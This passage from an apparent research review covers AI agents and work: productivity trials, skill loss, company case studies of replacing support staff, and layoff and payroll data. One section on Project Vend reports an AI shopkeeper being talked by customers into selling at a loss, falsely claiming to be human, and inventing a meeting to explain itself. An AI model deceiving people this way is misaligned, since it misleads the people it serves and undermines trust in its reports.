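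METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. The ten returning developers now finished tasks 18% faster with AI (95% confidence interval from 38% faster to 9% slower). New recruits were 4% faster (15% faster to 9% slower). Both intervals include zero effect.

METR believes the true gain was probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would halve the time for four of them and not affect the other six. The true saving is 20%. If the developer withholds three of the four, the trial will measure a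 saving of about 7%.

Delegation also makes working time harder to define. Some developers started an agent on one task and did something else until it finished, so they struggled to report how long the first task took. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models do speed developers up, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much.

### Unfamiliar languages and the value of expertise

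Agents may change which tasks a worker can take on, as well as how fast the worker finishes them. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (Quispe and Xu, 2026) examined whether Claude Code lets programmers work in languages they had not used before. The study followed 5,346 developers on GitHub for 28 months and dated each developer's adoption by their first change that named Claude as co-author.

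In the month they adopted an agent, developers used an average of 2.5 more programming languages than their previous monthly average of 0.9. About 1.2 of these were languages the developer had never used before in the observed record. Specialists, who had worked in few languages, took up two to three times as many new ones as equally active generalists. This fits the idea that the agent removes a barrier to working in unfamiliar languages, because specialists have more languages left to try.

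Quispe and Xu say that this is a wider range of production, not of skill. A Python programmer who delivers a project in Rust by directing an agent has not necessarily learned Rust. About two-thirds of the increase remained when they excluded every change co-authored by Claude, which might suggest some learning, but developers can also use AI without recording it. The project may also have caused the adoption, since a programmer who decides to write something in Rust may install Claude Code for that reason.

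Knowing the subject still seems to matter. In Anthropic's analysis, Claude rated how well users understood the task, whatever their job title. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they can say exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and notice when it mishandles a case at month-end.

Novices reached verified success, meaning success backed by evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions, while users rated intermediate or higher did so in 28% to 33%. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. The agent took about 12 actions per prompt for experts and 5 for novices. A background in programming mattered much less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%.

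Anthropic concludes that people who know a subject get more from agents, and that most of the benefit comes from being competent rather than outstanding. The pattern is credible, but the measurement probably exaggerates it. Anthropic judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly could make its user look less expert. Everyone in the data also used an agent. To show that delegation increases the benefit of expertise, researchers would have to compare the gap between experts and novices who use agents with the gap between those who work without them.

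Other evidence is mixed. In Sarkar's study, more experienced developers accepted a larger share of the agent's code, perhaps because they gave better instructions or could judge the result more quickly. But at the company that He and colleagues studied, engineers at every level of seniority gained by similar proportions. The largest gain, about 86%, went to managers, many of whom had written little code before. Ide and Talamàs predicted that AI co-workers would most help the most knowledgeable people, and the results so far support this more strongly for knowledge of the task than for rank.

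### Lost practice and fewer tasks for beginners

If checking an agent's work takes expertise, workers need a way to gain it. People have usually gained it by doing the tasks that agents now take over, and several experiments suggest that they learn less when AI does the work.

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT (2026)* compared 29 students who had AI help with 26 who did not. The students with AI scored higher on the coding tasks (0.89 versus 0.69) and finished the hardest task in about half the time. But immediately afterwards, only 48% of them could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 85% of the others. At a later test, 41% of the students with AI could not recall any line, compared with 4% of the others. This is weak evidence of lost skill, because programmers don't need to memorise code, but it suggests that many of the students with AI had not closely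 read what they handed in.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development (2026)* tested participants on logic puzzles, first with the option of asking a simulated AI for help and then without it. Participants asked more often when requests were made easier, and those who asked did worse once they were on their own. Weaker solvers may have asked more, which would explain some of the difference. The researchers think later performance depends on how much independent thinking people do while help is available.

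In programming too, how people use AI affects how much they understand. In an Anthropic experiment reported by ITPro, some participants had the AI write code and then worked out for themselves how it functioned, or asked the AI to explain it. They took longer but understood more. Workers under pressure to double their output may not feel free to spend the extra time.

An employer may be unable to tell who has learned, because two programmers can submit equally good work when one uses AI to practise more effectively and the other uses it to avoid practising. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of the programming contest site Codeforces from 2018 to 2025 and looked for signs of AI use in their practice, such as solving more problems on the first attempt. The results are consistent with the idea that exams prohibiting AI can distinguish these two kinds of user,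 though ordinary work samples would not.

Beginners face the greatest risk because they often cannot judge their own progress. *Educating the Agentic Engineer (2026)* reports that struggling students who use AI often finish with an "illusion of competence", believing they did better than they did. The same review notes that some novices use generated code to understand the problem and are no worse off. The outcome depends on how teachers and employers organise the work.

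Even juniors who keep their jobs may get less practice, and hiring fewer juniors would make the problem worse. A trainee bookkeeper who has never reconciled an account by hand has to approve an agent's reconciliation without having seen how duplicate payments usually arise. The firm could ask trainees to do every fifth reconciliation themselves, though this would take longer. If it doesn't, the damage might not appear until the experienced staff retire, and the experiments are far too short to measure it.

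### Workload, autonomy and blame

Delegation has not obviously given developers more free time. At the company with the doubling target, the average number of active days per developer rose from 14.1 to 15.2 a month, and activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. He and colleagues estimate that the extra days explain at most a fifth of the increase in output. The pressure of the target may have lengthened the working day as much as the agents did. The doubled review load probably also made the day less pleasant, though the researchers did not ask developers about this.

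There is less evidence on autonomy, and it points both ways. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53, and found that people were succeeding at work outside their usual expertise and felt both hope and concern. *More Than Productivity?* (Tang, Zhao and Karahanna, 2026) similarly concludes that agents move developers from implementing decisions towards making them, which seems to give them more autonomy. But some employers have taken away the choice of whether to use AI. He and colleagues cite Shopify, which made effective use of AI a basic expectation of every employee, and Coinbase, which dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools.

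People can also lose a kind of work they liked. *Fragments (2026)*, a column on the software writer Martin Fowler's website, describes the move to "supervisory engineering" as a traumatic change in what programmers do and the skills they need. Yet many of METR's participants did not want to go back to working without AI. One compared it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

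The evidence is weakest on responsibility for errors. Pull request records show who approved a change but not who took the blame if it failed. A reviewer with twice as many changes to approve has half the time to read each one but is still formally responsible for all of them. Baumann and colleagues add that agents rarely signal uncertainty, so users usually find errors only by inspecting the work. An employer that holds reviewers responsible therefore needs to limit how much each of them approves, or decide openly which changes can go through without human review.

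### How far this carries over to other work

The need to specify tasks and to check and correct the results is probably much the same in any office job, but checking will often take more work than in software or accounting, where many errors show up automatically. Someone who delegates a market analysis may have to redo much of the research to verify it, so human checking could limit the pace of work more there than in software.

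In one experiment, Sinan Aral and Harang Ju assigned more than 2,000 people to create adverts for a think tank, working either with other people or with AI agents. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Agents Make Humans More Productive, MIT Researchers Say*, those with agents sent 23% fewer social messages, were 60% more productive per worker and produced better advertising copy. An advert is short enough to judge at a glance, so checking took little time. Measuring output per worker also favours teams with agents, because the AI partner doesn't count as a worker.

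Longer written work looks more like software. Anthropic reports that social scientists can now hand core research tasks to coding agents, and that they are more optimistic about AI helping to write publishable papers than about its effect on their field as a whole. One fear is that peer reviewers, usually unpaid volunteers, will have too many papers to read. A company can hire more reviewers or slow its authors down, but no single employer controls how many papers researchers submit.

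Even where checking is quick, workers may find it unsatisfying. *Rethinking AI in Knowledge Work*, by a Microsoft research team, describes people who use AI for emails, reports and presentations and wonder whether they are still doing the thinking or only validating the machine's output. For a bookkeeper, the answer may depend on whether the agent leaves them the disputed invoices to resolve or only finished work to approve.

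## Have employers replaced staff with agents?

Some employers have replaced staff with agents, mostly in customer support. At Klarna and Salesforce, agents now handle at least half of customer conversations, and both companies employ fewer people than before, either in support or overall. But neither has handed all of its support work to agents, and Klarna began recruiting people for support again in 2025. Outside support, it is harder to tell how much agents have contributed to job cuts, because companies seldom say which tasks the agents took over.

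### Klarna

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, made one of the best-known early claims. In February 2024 it said a chatbot it had built with OpenAI was doing the work of 700 customer service workers. According to Customer Experience Dive, the chatbot handled 2.3 million chats in its first month, about two-thirds of the total, and resolved them in under two minutes on average. Klarna calls it an assistant, but it works as an agent because it deals with customers without staff directing each step.

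The figure of 700 measures an amount of work, not the number of people Klarna dismissed. Klarna outsources customer service, so many of the people who would otherwise have answered those chats worked for other companies. Its own workforce shrank from 5,000 to 3,800 in about a year, but Finextra reports that this happened because Klarna did not replace people who left. Fortune (2024) reported that Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, hoped to get down to 2,000 but had not set a deadline.

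In 2025 Siemiatkowski changed course and said that customers must always be able to reach a person. Klarna started a pilot to bring in students, professionals and entrepreneurs to work in customer support, partly to replace its thousands of outsourced workers. CX Today's *Klarna Redeploys Staff to Customer Service* reports that the company also moved some of its marketing, engineering and legal staff into customer service, and calls this a U-turn.

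Klarna changed its approach to human staff more than its use of AI. The chatbot still handled two-thirds of inquiries during the pilot, and Klarna reported that response times had improved by 82% since launch and that repeat issues had fallen by 25%. The drop in repeat issues is the better sign of quality, since customers whose problems remain unsolved often come back, though some just give up. By early 2026, Klarna estimated that the chatbot was doing the work of more than 850 full-time agents, up from 2024, according to *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support* by the investment research firm Sacra. The report also describes a new group of human agents, recruited from Klarna's own customers, who log in when demand is high.

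### Salesforce

Marc Benioff, who had promoted "digital labor" in 2024, said on a podcast in the summer of 2025 that his company, Salesforce, had cut its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000. Outlook Business' *AI Agents Replaced 4,000 Customer Support Jobs at Salesforce* reports that the cut took place within eight months and that the company had more than 76,000 employees. According to Briefly's *4,000 Salesforce customer service jobs cut due to AI*, agents and people had each handled about 1.5 million conversations over the same period, and Benioff found it "stunning" that customer satisfaction was about the same for both.

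Similar satisfaction scores don't show that the agents were as good as the staff. If the agents mostly answered simple questions and passed the difficult ones to staff, the agents should have scored higher. A fair comparison would give both groups the same kinds of problem.

The reduction of 4,000 is also not a count of layoffs. In Oneindia's *Salesforce Layoffs*, a company spokesperson said that support cases had declined, that Salesforce no longer needed to "actively backfill" support engineer roles, and that it had moved hundreds of employees into professional services, sales and other areas. This accounts for some of the 4,000, but it doesn't show how many of the rest lost their jobs and how many left by choice.

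About a month before the podcast, Benioff had argued that agents would not cause mass unemployment because they were not reliable enough to automate jobs fully (Kahn, 2025, *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff on why AI agents won't lead to mass unemployment*). The two statements are compatible, since an agent can reduce the number of positions without being able to do any one person's whole job.

By May 2026, programmers' jobs were also under pressure. Fortune (2026) reported that Salesforce was still hiring salespeople but limiting the number of engineers, and quoted Benioff on the "even more dramatic capabilities" of new coding agents.

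### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

Commonwealth Bank tried to cut support jobs before it knew how much work its voice bot would save. In July 2025 it announced that it no longer needed 45 customer service roles after introducing the bot to sort incoming calls. The bank said the bot had reduced the number of calls. According to TechRadar's *Now that's an embarassing U-turn*, the Finance Sector Union replied that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones.

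Within weeks the bank reversed the decision, apologised and admitted to Information Age that its assessment had been wrong. It let the affected staff stay, move to another role or take a voluntary exit, according to iTnews' *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*, though headlines often described this as rehiring. It is one of several companies that dropped plans to automate support teams, according to ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked*.

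The bank continued to cut jobs after the reversal. In 2026 it announced about 120 more cuts, after an earlier round of about 300, while spending A$90 million on a programme to teach employees AI skills. Henderson (2026) reports in *Australia's Biggest Bank to Cut 120 More Jobs Amid AI Push* that 43 of the 120 were at Bankwest, a subsidiary, and that automation directly affected only six of those. Someone who read only the headline could easily attribute all 120 to AI.

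### Block

Block, the payments company behind Square and Cash App, made much deeper cuts in 2026, and they went well beyond customer support. It dismissed more than 40% of its staff in a restructuring that cost about $495 million. In August its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI was helping Block build and release products faster with little more than half of its former workforce, and that other businesses could do the same (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*).

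The company's finances have held up so far. 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, puts third-quarter gross profit at $3.2 billion, up 22% from a year earlier, and product development spending at $636 million, down 11%. It concludes that AI and automation are making up for the lost staff.

The figures are compatible with that conclusion but don't establish it. Most of the growth came from Cash App, whose gross profit rose 27% although its monthly accounts rose only 4%. *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth* (Shaju and Srivastava, 2026) also credits steady consumer spending. A payments company can keep earning money for some time from products its former employees built, so a few good quarters are a weak test of whether agents can replace those employees.

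Product development spending also fell much less than headcount. The 11% drop saves roughly $79 million a quarter, so those savings alone would take more than six quarters to cover the cost of the restructuring. Block must have saved money in other departments too, so the true period is probably shorter. The gap between the falls in spending and headcount suggests either that most of the cuts were outside product development or that part of the savings went to other things, such as AI tools and higher pay for remaining staff.

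There is little public evidence about quality. Court filings made public in October showed that the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, was investigating whether Block had given too little help to customers whose accounts were frozen, according to Insider Monkey's *Block (XYZ) Grew Lending-Led Gross Profit 43%*. Nothing so far connects the complaints with the job cuts. Dorsey also has a commercial reason to present the reorganisation as a success, because Block now sells the AI tools it developed for its own staff.

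### An agent in charge of a shop

All of these companies kept people working alongside their agents. In 2025, Anthropic and a partner, Andon Labs, tried something closer to full delegation by putting a version of Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, told the model to make a profit by stocking products from wholesalers and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The model, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, keep notes, talk to customers on Slack and set prices.

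Anthropic concluded that "we would not hire Claudius". The agent was good at finding suppliers of unusual products but bad at running the shop, which lost money. Its customers, who were Anthropic employees, talked it into selling goods, including tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss. It also once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. When employees pointed out that it had no body, it sent several emails to the company's security staff, then invented a meeting at which someone had explained the episode as an April Fools' joke.

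The company traced most of the failures to a poor scaffold and to training that had made the model too eager to please.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes a second phase in which Claudius got newer models and customer-tracking software, and the business expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that legal problems and manipulation by customers remained serious obstacles.

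Anthropic kept changing the setup, so the results can't separate the effect of better models from that of better tools. The shop was also unusual because its customers enjoyed tricking the shopkeeper and its owner could afford the losses. The published results are a year old, and today's models would probably do better. But even in the profitable version, the agent ran the shop well on most days and still made a kind of mistake that few human managers would make.

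### How Challenger counts AI layoffs

Individual cases don't show how common it is for employers to replace staff with agents. The most widely quoted count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that employers hire to help dismissed staff find new jobs. Each month it adds up the job cuts that US-based employers have announced and sorts them by industry, state and the reason the employer gave. It has tracked AI as a separate reason since 2023.

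In November 2026, employers announced 75,321 job cuts and attributed 20,992 of them, or 28%, to AI. The AI total was the highest since May and more than 16 times October's, according to 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026). The table compares the first eleven months of 2026 with the same period of 2025, using Challenger's figures as reported by 中财网, Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*, and BenefitsPRO (2025).

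| | January–November 2025 | January–November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All announced cuts | 1,170,821 | 692,510 |
| Cuts attributed to AI | 54,694 | 142,393 |
| AI's share | 4.7% | 20.6% |
| Cuts for all other reasons | 1,116,127 | 550,117 |

Job cuts attributed to AI rose by 160%, but AI's share of all cuts more than quadrupled because cuts for other reasons halved. More than half of the fall in total cuts came from government, which had announced very large cuts in 2025. If the total had stayed at its 2025 level, AI's share would have been about 12%.

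The monthly figures depend heavily on a few large announcements. In November, Procter & Gamble said it would cut the workforce that makes and ships its products by 20% to 30% by 2030. Announced cuts in consumer products reached 16,807 that month. In Ohio, where the company is based, they reached 15,790, compared with 1,380 a year earlier. Procter & Gamble probably accounts for most of both figures and may also account for most of the AI total. If so, November's jump mainly reflects one company's four-year plan for factories and warehouses, where "automation" often means machinery.

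Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, sees a broader change. "What is different is who is citing it," he said in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026), pointing to consumer goods makers and insurers. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts for all reasons in November, their highest monthly total on record.

Employers have attributed 214,218 job cuts to AI since 2023, according to Challenger figures reported by 中财网. Two-thirds of those cuts came in the first eleven months of 2026. The count relies on the reasons employers give, so it does not show that AI caused the cuts.

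### Why the counts can be too high

Employers may cite AI for job cuts because telling investors about greater efficiency sounds better than admitting to falling sales. The Australian union accused Commonwealth Bank of trying to "dress up job cuts as innovation" (The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*). The bank's admission shows that it misjudged the workload, but not whether it was also looking for an excuse.

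Some companies lay off staff to pay for AI, even though AI doesn't take over their work. Suppose a company spends an extra $100 million on computing for AI. To keep its budget level, it dismisses 500 people who cost $200,000 each. AI is the real reason for the layoffs, but the remaining staff have to do the dismissed employees' work or the company has to stop doing it.

The stated reasons are often vague as well. *Companies That Have Replaced Workers with AI in 2025 and 2026* (O'Sullivan, 2024, last updated July 2026) includes the software company monday.com, which cut about 620 jobs. Its managers said they were responding to AI's effect on the industry but did not intend to replace the employees directly with AI. According to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), Challenger and the labour data company Lightcast argue that a plan that cites AI should name the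 work that AI changes. Salesforce's account of its support staff mostly meets that test, but Dorsey's general claim about faster products does not.

The research firm Gartner used a stricter definition. It examined 1.4 million layoffs from 2025 and attributed less than 1% to productivity gains from AI, according to TechTarget's *AI is supposed to cut lots of jobs?*. Employers in Challenger's count cited AI for almost 5% that year. The two samples differ, but the gap suggests that many layoffs attributed to AI in 2025 had little to do with agents or assistants doing the work. Models have improved a lot since then, so the proportion for 2026 could be quite different.

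### Why the counts can be too low

An employer can reduce its staff without layoffs by not replacing people who leave. If a quarter of a 1,000-person support department leaves each year, the company can remove 250 posts in twelve months with no announcement for Challenger to include in its total. Klarna shrank this way, and Salesforce did so at least in part. Applicants who would otherwise have been hired lose out, but no list of layoffs includes them.

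Outsourcing hides more of the effect. When a company gives its calls to an agent and ends a contract with a call centre, its own headcount does not change. The call centre may dismiss people because it lost a client, and may not mention AI. Many call centres are also outside the United States, so a count of layoffs by US-based employers would exclude theirs even if the reason were clear. It would also exclude layoffs at Klarna and Commonwealth Bank.

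Employers may also avoid mentioning AI because, as O'Sullivan points out, most don't want a reputation for replacing workers with it. Others may mention it to impress investors, and the stronger motive probably varies by company. Announcements alone can't show whether companies overstate AI's role more than they understate it, so estimates of its overall effect need data on hiring and employment.

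### Altman's revised forecast

Sam Altman had expected support jobs to go first. In Washington in July 2025, he said that some areas of the job market would be "totally, totally gone" and gave customer support as his example, according to Tangermann's *Fresh Customer Service Hell*. That September, he was still confident that AI would replace many people who do support work by phone or computer, Husain reported in *Sam Altman on AI and jobs*.

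Altman sounded different in May 2026, when Matt Comyn, the chief executive of Commonwealth Bank, interviewed him at a conference. He said he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then and was "delighted to be wrong about this", but warned that the risk to jobs might still materialise. The Reuters account, carried in Claims Journal as *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (2026), adds that he had let an AI answer his emails and Slack messages but went back to answering some himself because people care about dealing with a person.

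*Sam Altman Softens Stance on AI Replacing Jobs* (Willing, 2026) contrasts these remarks with Altman's earlier forecast for customer support. But the remarks were about entry-level office work in general, and Altman did not specifically withdraw the forecast. His own inbox is also a poor guide to a call centre, because colleagues who write to him want to hear from him personally, while a customer who asks about a refund mostly wants the refund. The evidence from Klarna and Salesforce suggests he was more accurate about support than about office jobs in general, though "totally gone" was still a large exaggeration.

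By August, Altman was blaming the slow pace of change on the economy, which he said had "so much inertia" (Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI*). His later tone also suited OpenAI, which was preparing to sell shares to the public in May and had good reason to sound less threatening.

### Which work moved and where people stayed

In these cases, the work fully handed to agents is mostly short, routine customer conversations. These are numerous and need little knowledge of earlier events, and a person can step in when the agent fails. On Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño's scale, each conversation is fully delegated, but the support department's work as a whole is only partly delegated.

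People continued to handle unusual problems, important customers and callers who wanted a human. Salesforce also kept hiring salespeople. The division of work between people and AI at Block is unclear, because Dorsey has credited AI with the company's overall speed more than with particular tasks.

The conversations left for staff are harder and take longer, which helps explain why companies misjudge how many people they need. Suppose a department gets 300 chats a day. Two hundred are simple and take a person 5 minutes each, and the other hundred are hard and take 20 minutes each. An agent that handles every simple chat deals with two-thirds of the conversations but saves only 1,000 of the 3,000 minutes. The department still needs two-thirds of its staff, and they now spend the whole day on hard cases. If the agent also hands them customers who are already annoyed, as in the Alibaba experiment,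 the saving is even smaller.

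## What do employment, hiring and pay data show?

Data on the workforce as a whole up to 2026 show no general loss of jobs to AI, but US employers have hired fewer people in their early twenties for the occupations most exposed to it. Economists disagree about how much of this decline AI has caused. Most of the data come from years when people used AI mainly as an assistant, so they contain little evidence about agents.

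### The November 2026 jobs report

US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, although economists had expected them to add 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The government also removed 78,000 jobs from its estimates for September and October. Yet unemployment fell to 4.0% in November.

The job count comes from a survey of employers and the unemployment rate from a survey of households, so the two can move in different directions. The rate counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that the labour force shrank by about 178,000 in November, which helped lower the rate. One economist he quotes still called the report "awesomely strong", because few people were left to hire.

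Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, treats the fall in jobs mostly as noise. The labour force is growing so slowly that a few tens of thousands of new jobs a month can keep unemployment steady, and an occasional month of job losses is normal. Employers added an average of 58,000 jobs a month over the previous six months, and unemployment fell by 0.27 percentage points.

The job losses by industry in November don't suggest that AI was the cause either. Leisure and hospitality lost 31,000 jobs, mostly in work that a language model can't do, while manufacturing gained 13,000, helped by investment in AI. But AI could still have reduced hiring in some offices without affecting the national totals, if other employers made up the difference.

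Comparing occupations is a better test of AI's effect on jobs. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a July 2026 brief by Mahoney, McEntarfer and Wahal from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, compared the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the least exposed fifth. Since 2022, unemployment had risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth and by 0.85 in the least exposed. In October, Yale's Budget Lab also found no clear effect of AI on employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

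### Young workers in the payroll records

The best-known evidence of harm concerns a much smaller group. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for employers of more than 26 million US workers. Their main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees. They sorted occupations into five groups by Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores, then tracked employment by age within each group.

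| Group | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All workers | about +6% |
| All workers in the most exposed group of occupations | about +4% |
| Aged 35–40, all occupations | +11% |
| Aged 22–25, all occupations | −2% |
| Aged 22–25, three least exposed groups | about +10% |
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed groups | about −11% |

The study's headline figure comes from the last two rows. For every 100 young workers in exposed occupations in November 2022, there were 89 in June 2026. If their numbers had grown as fast as in other occupations, there would have been 110. The shortfall is therefore

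1 − 89/110 = 19%

Older workers show no comparable gap. That makes explanations such as a slump in demand for software less likely, because a slump should affect experienced developers as well as new ones.

A fall of this size hardly affects total employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. An 11% fall among these exposed young workers amounts to at most 0.6% of all jobs in the sample, spread over three and a half years. Consistent with this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find no sign of widespread job losses.

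Employers reduced the number of young workers mostly by hiring fewer of them. Young workers left their jobs less often after 2022, and the drop was at least as large in occupations highly exposed to AI as in the least exposed ones.

### Where people hand over the task

The study also compares employment in each occupation with the shares of "automation" and "augmentation" conversations in the Anthropic Economic Index. These labels describe the style of a conversation with Claude. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard-deviation increase in the automation share (a typical difference between occupations). The gap was under 4 points for those aged 26 to 30 and close to zero for workers over 40. Augmentation had no clear relationship with young people's employment, but was associated with slightly faster growth for workers over 40.

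This is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, since higher interest rates would not obviously reduce junior hiring most where people give Claude whole tasks. However, routine work is easy to hand over in one instruction, and firms often give it to juniors, so anything else that led employers to cut routine junior jobs could produce a similar pattern. The index also describes the habits of Claude's users, who may work for quite different employers from those in the payroll data.

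Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge people learn from textbooks, which is most of what new graduates offer, and complements what people learn through experience. Young people's employment grew more slowly in occupations that depend on textbook knowledge, but this link is no longer statistically significant once the researchers control for the share of graduates in each occupation.

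### Weak points in the payroll estimate

Early versions of the study emphasised a stricter comparison, between jobs more and less exposed to AI at the same firm in the same month. A company that loses customers may stop hiring altogether, and if such companies happen to employ many young people in exposed jobs, the simple comparison will make AI look responsible for the drop in hiring.

These estimates have become less certain. In August 2025 the within-firm decline for young workers in the most exposed group was 11.7 log points, which at this size are close to percentages. Under the same rules for including firms, the latest data show a decline of 5.3, which is not clearly different from zero. The decline in the second most exposed group did not shrink, at 12.8 compared with 10.5 earlier. Under looser rules, both declines are statistically significant, at 6.8 and 11.3. The most exposed group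 now shows the smaller decline, which is puzzling if AI is the cause.

Adjusting for education also weakens the result. In the sample of firms observed since 2018, employment of young workers in the most exposed group fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed. The gap halves to 9 points when the researchers compare occupations with similar shares of graduates. They note that this adjustment could remove part of AI's real effect, because exposed jobs are mostly graduate jobs. But it could also remove the effect of a separate problem among graduates, such as poorer schooling during the pandemic.

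The fall may also be larger in ADP's sample than in the whole economy. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed groups was 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The gaps are similar in the two sources for professional services, information and finance, at 23 and 21 points. The sources differ most in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing faster in the more exposed jobs. Changes in the survey's weights account for part of the difference. Some young people who could not get an office job at a large firm may also have found one at a school or hospital.

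### Did the decline begin before ChatGPT?

Critics argue that the decline started too early for AI to be the cause. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Iscenko and Curto Millet found that job postings in exposed occupations were already falling by then, and concluded that the timing fits interest rates better than language models. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* reports that Frank and colleagues found similar results.

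Firms had also hired heavily during the pandemic, especially for jobs that people could do from home. In the payroll data, the most exposed group gained about 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020 and has since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier gain and returned the gap to its 2018–2019 level by November 2022. The most exposed group then kept falling relative to the least exposed for more than three years, even after interest rates had started to come down. Over-hiring can therefore explain the early part of the fall much better than the rest.

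A tax change is another possible cause. From 2022, US companies could no longer deduct the full cost of research, including software development, in the year they paid for it, which made developers more expensive in the short run. But the fall among young workers is almost as large when technology firms are excluded, and about the same when computer occupations are excluded, so the tax rule can't explain most of it.

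Studies conflict on how much remote work explains the apparent link between AI and junior hiring. Using online professional profiles and job postings, Lambert and Schindler found that much of the link disappears once they allow for how easily people can do a job from home, where beginners may learn less. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran the same analysis on payroll data and found instead that AI exposure mattered more than remote work. The result seems to depend on whose hiring each source records.

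A general hiring slowdown is harder to rule out. Employers of all kinds have been hiring and laying off fewer people, which hurts those who don't yet have a job. Workers also age out of the 22-to-25 group within four years, so their number soon shrinks without new hires. In reply, Brynjolfsson and colleagues report similar gaps among 18-to-21-year-olds and in jobs that don't require a degree, where the usual age of entry differs less.

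The table shows which causes each kind of comparison can largely rule out.

| Comparison | Largely rules out | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Younger and older workers in similarly exposed jobs | Falling demand for everyone in an occupation | Anything that mainly hurts beginners |
| All jobs except those in technology | Over-hiring by technology firms; the software tax rule | Over-hiring in other office work |
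| More and less exposed jobs at the same firm | Lost sales or higher borrowing costs that affect the whole firm | Changes specific to an occupation |
| More and less exposed jobs in the same industry | A slump in one industry | Changes to an occupation across industries |
| Current levels and those of 2018–2019 | A simple return to normal after the pandemic | Lasting changes since then, such as remote work |
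| Firms that adopt AI and firms that don't | Changes that affect all firms equally | Differences that led some firms to adopt AI |

In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) followed 65 million workers through their résumés and counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for people to build generative AI into its work. Adopters hired fewer people for junior roles. Another study, cited by SIEPR, found that firms' total employment grew by 10% in the two years after they adopted AI. Both findings can be true if firms grow while hiring fewer beginners. But firms that buy AI may already have been doing well, so AI may not have caused the growth.

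SIEPR sensibly attributes the first declines, around 2022, mainly to causes other than AI, since the models could do little then. In a later analysis with more controls, the decline among young workers became noticeable only in 2024. By then the models were much better and many more firms were using them, so a direct effect of AI is plausible.

### Job advertisements

Job advertisements can show a change in employers' plans before it appears in payroll data. *Displacement or Complementarity?* (Zakerinia, Chen and Srinivasan, 2025) examines whether employers wanted fewer people in jobs that AI could automate and more in jobs where people would work with it. The study used ChatGPT to rate more than 19,000 tasks for their automation potential. It classed occupations that mix tasks AI can do with tasks it can't, such as financial analyst or microbiologist, as prone to augmentation.

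After ChatGPT's launch, advertisements fell by 13% for automation-prone jobs and rose by 20% for augmentation-prone jobs, according to SUFE Academic Newsletter's *Enhance or Eliminate?* (2026), which reprints a Harvard Business School article on the research. Employers also asked for 7% fewer skills in automation-prone jobs and for more AI skills in augmentation-prone jobs. Autor and Thompson's theory predicts that an occupation that needs less expertise will attract more workers at lower pay. But employers advertised fewer of the jobs that needed fewer skills, so AI may have reduced demand for workers by more than lower pay could increase it.

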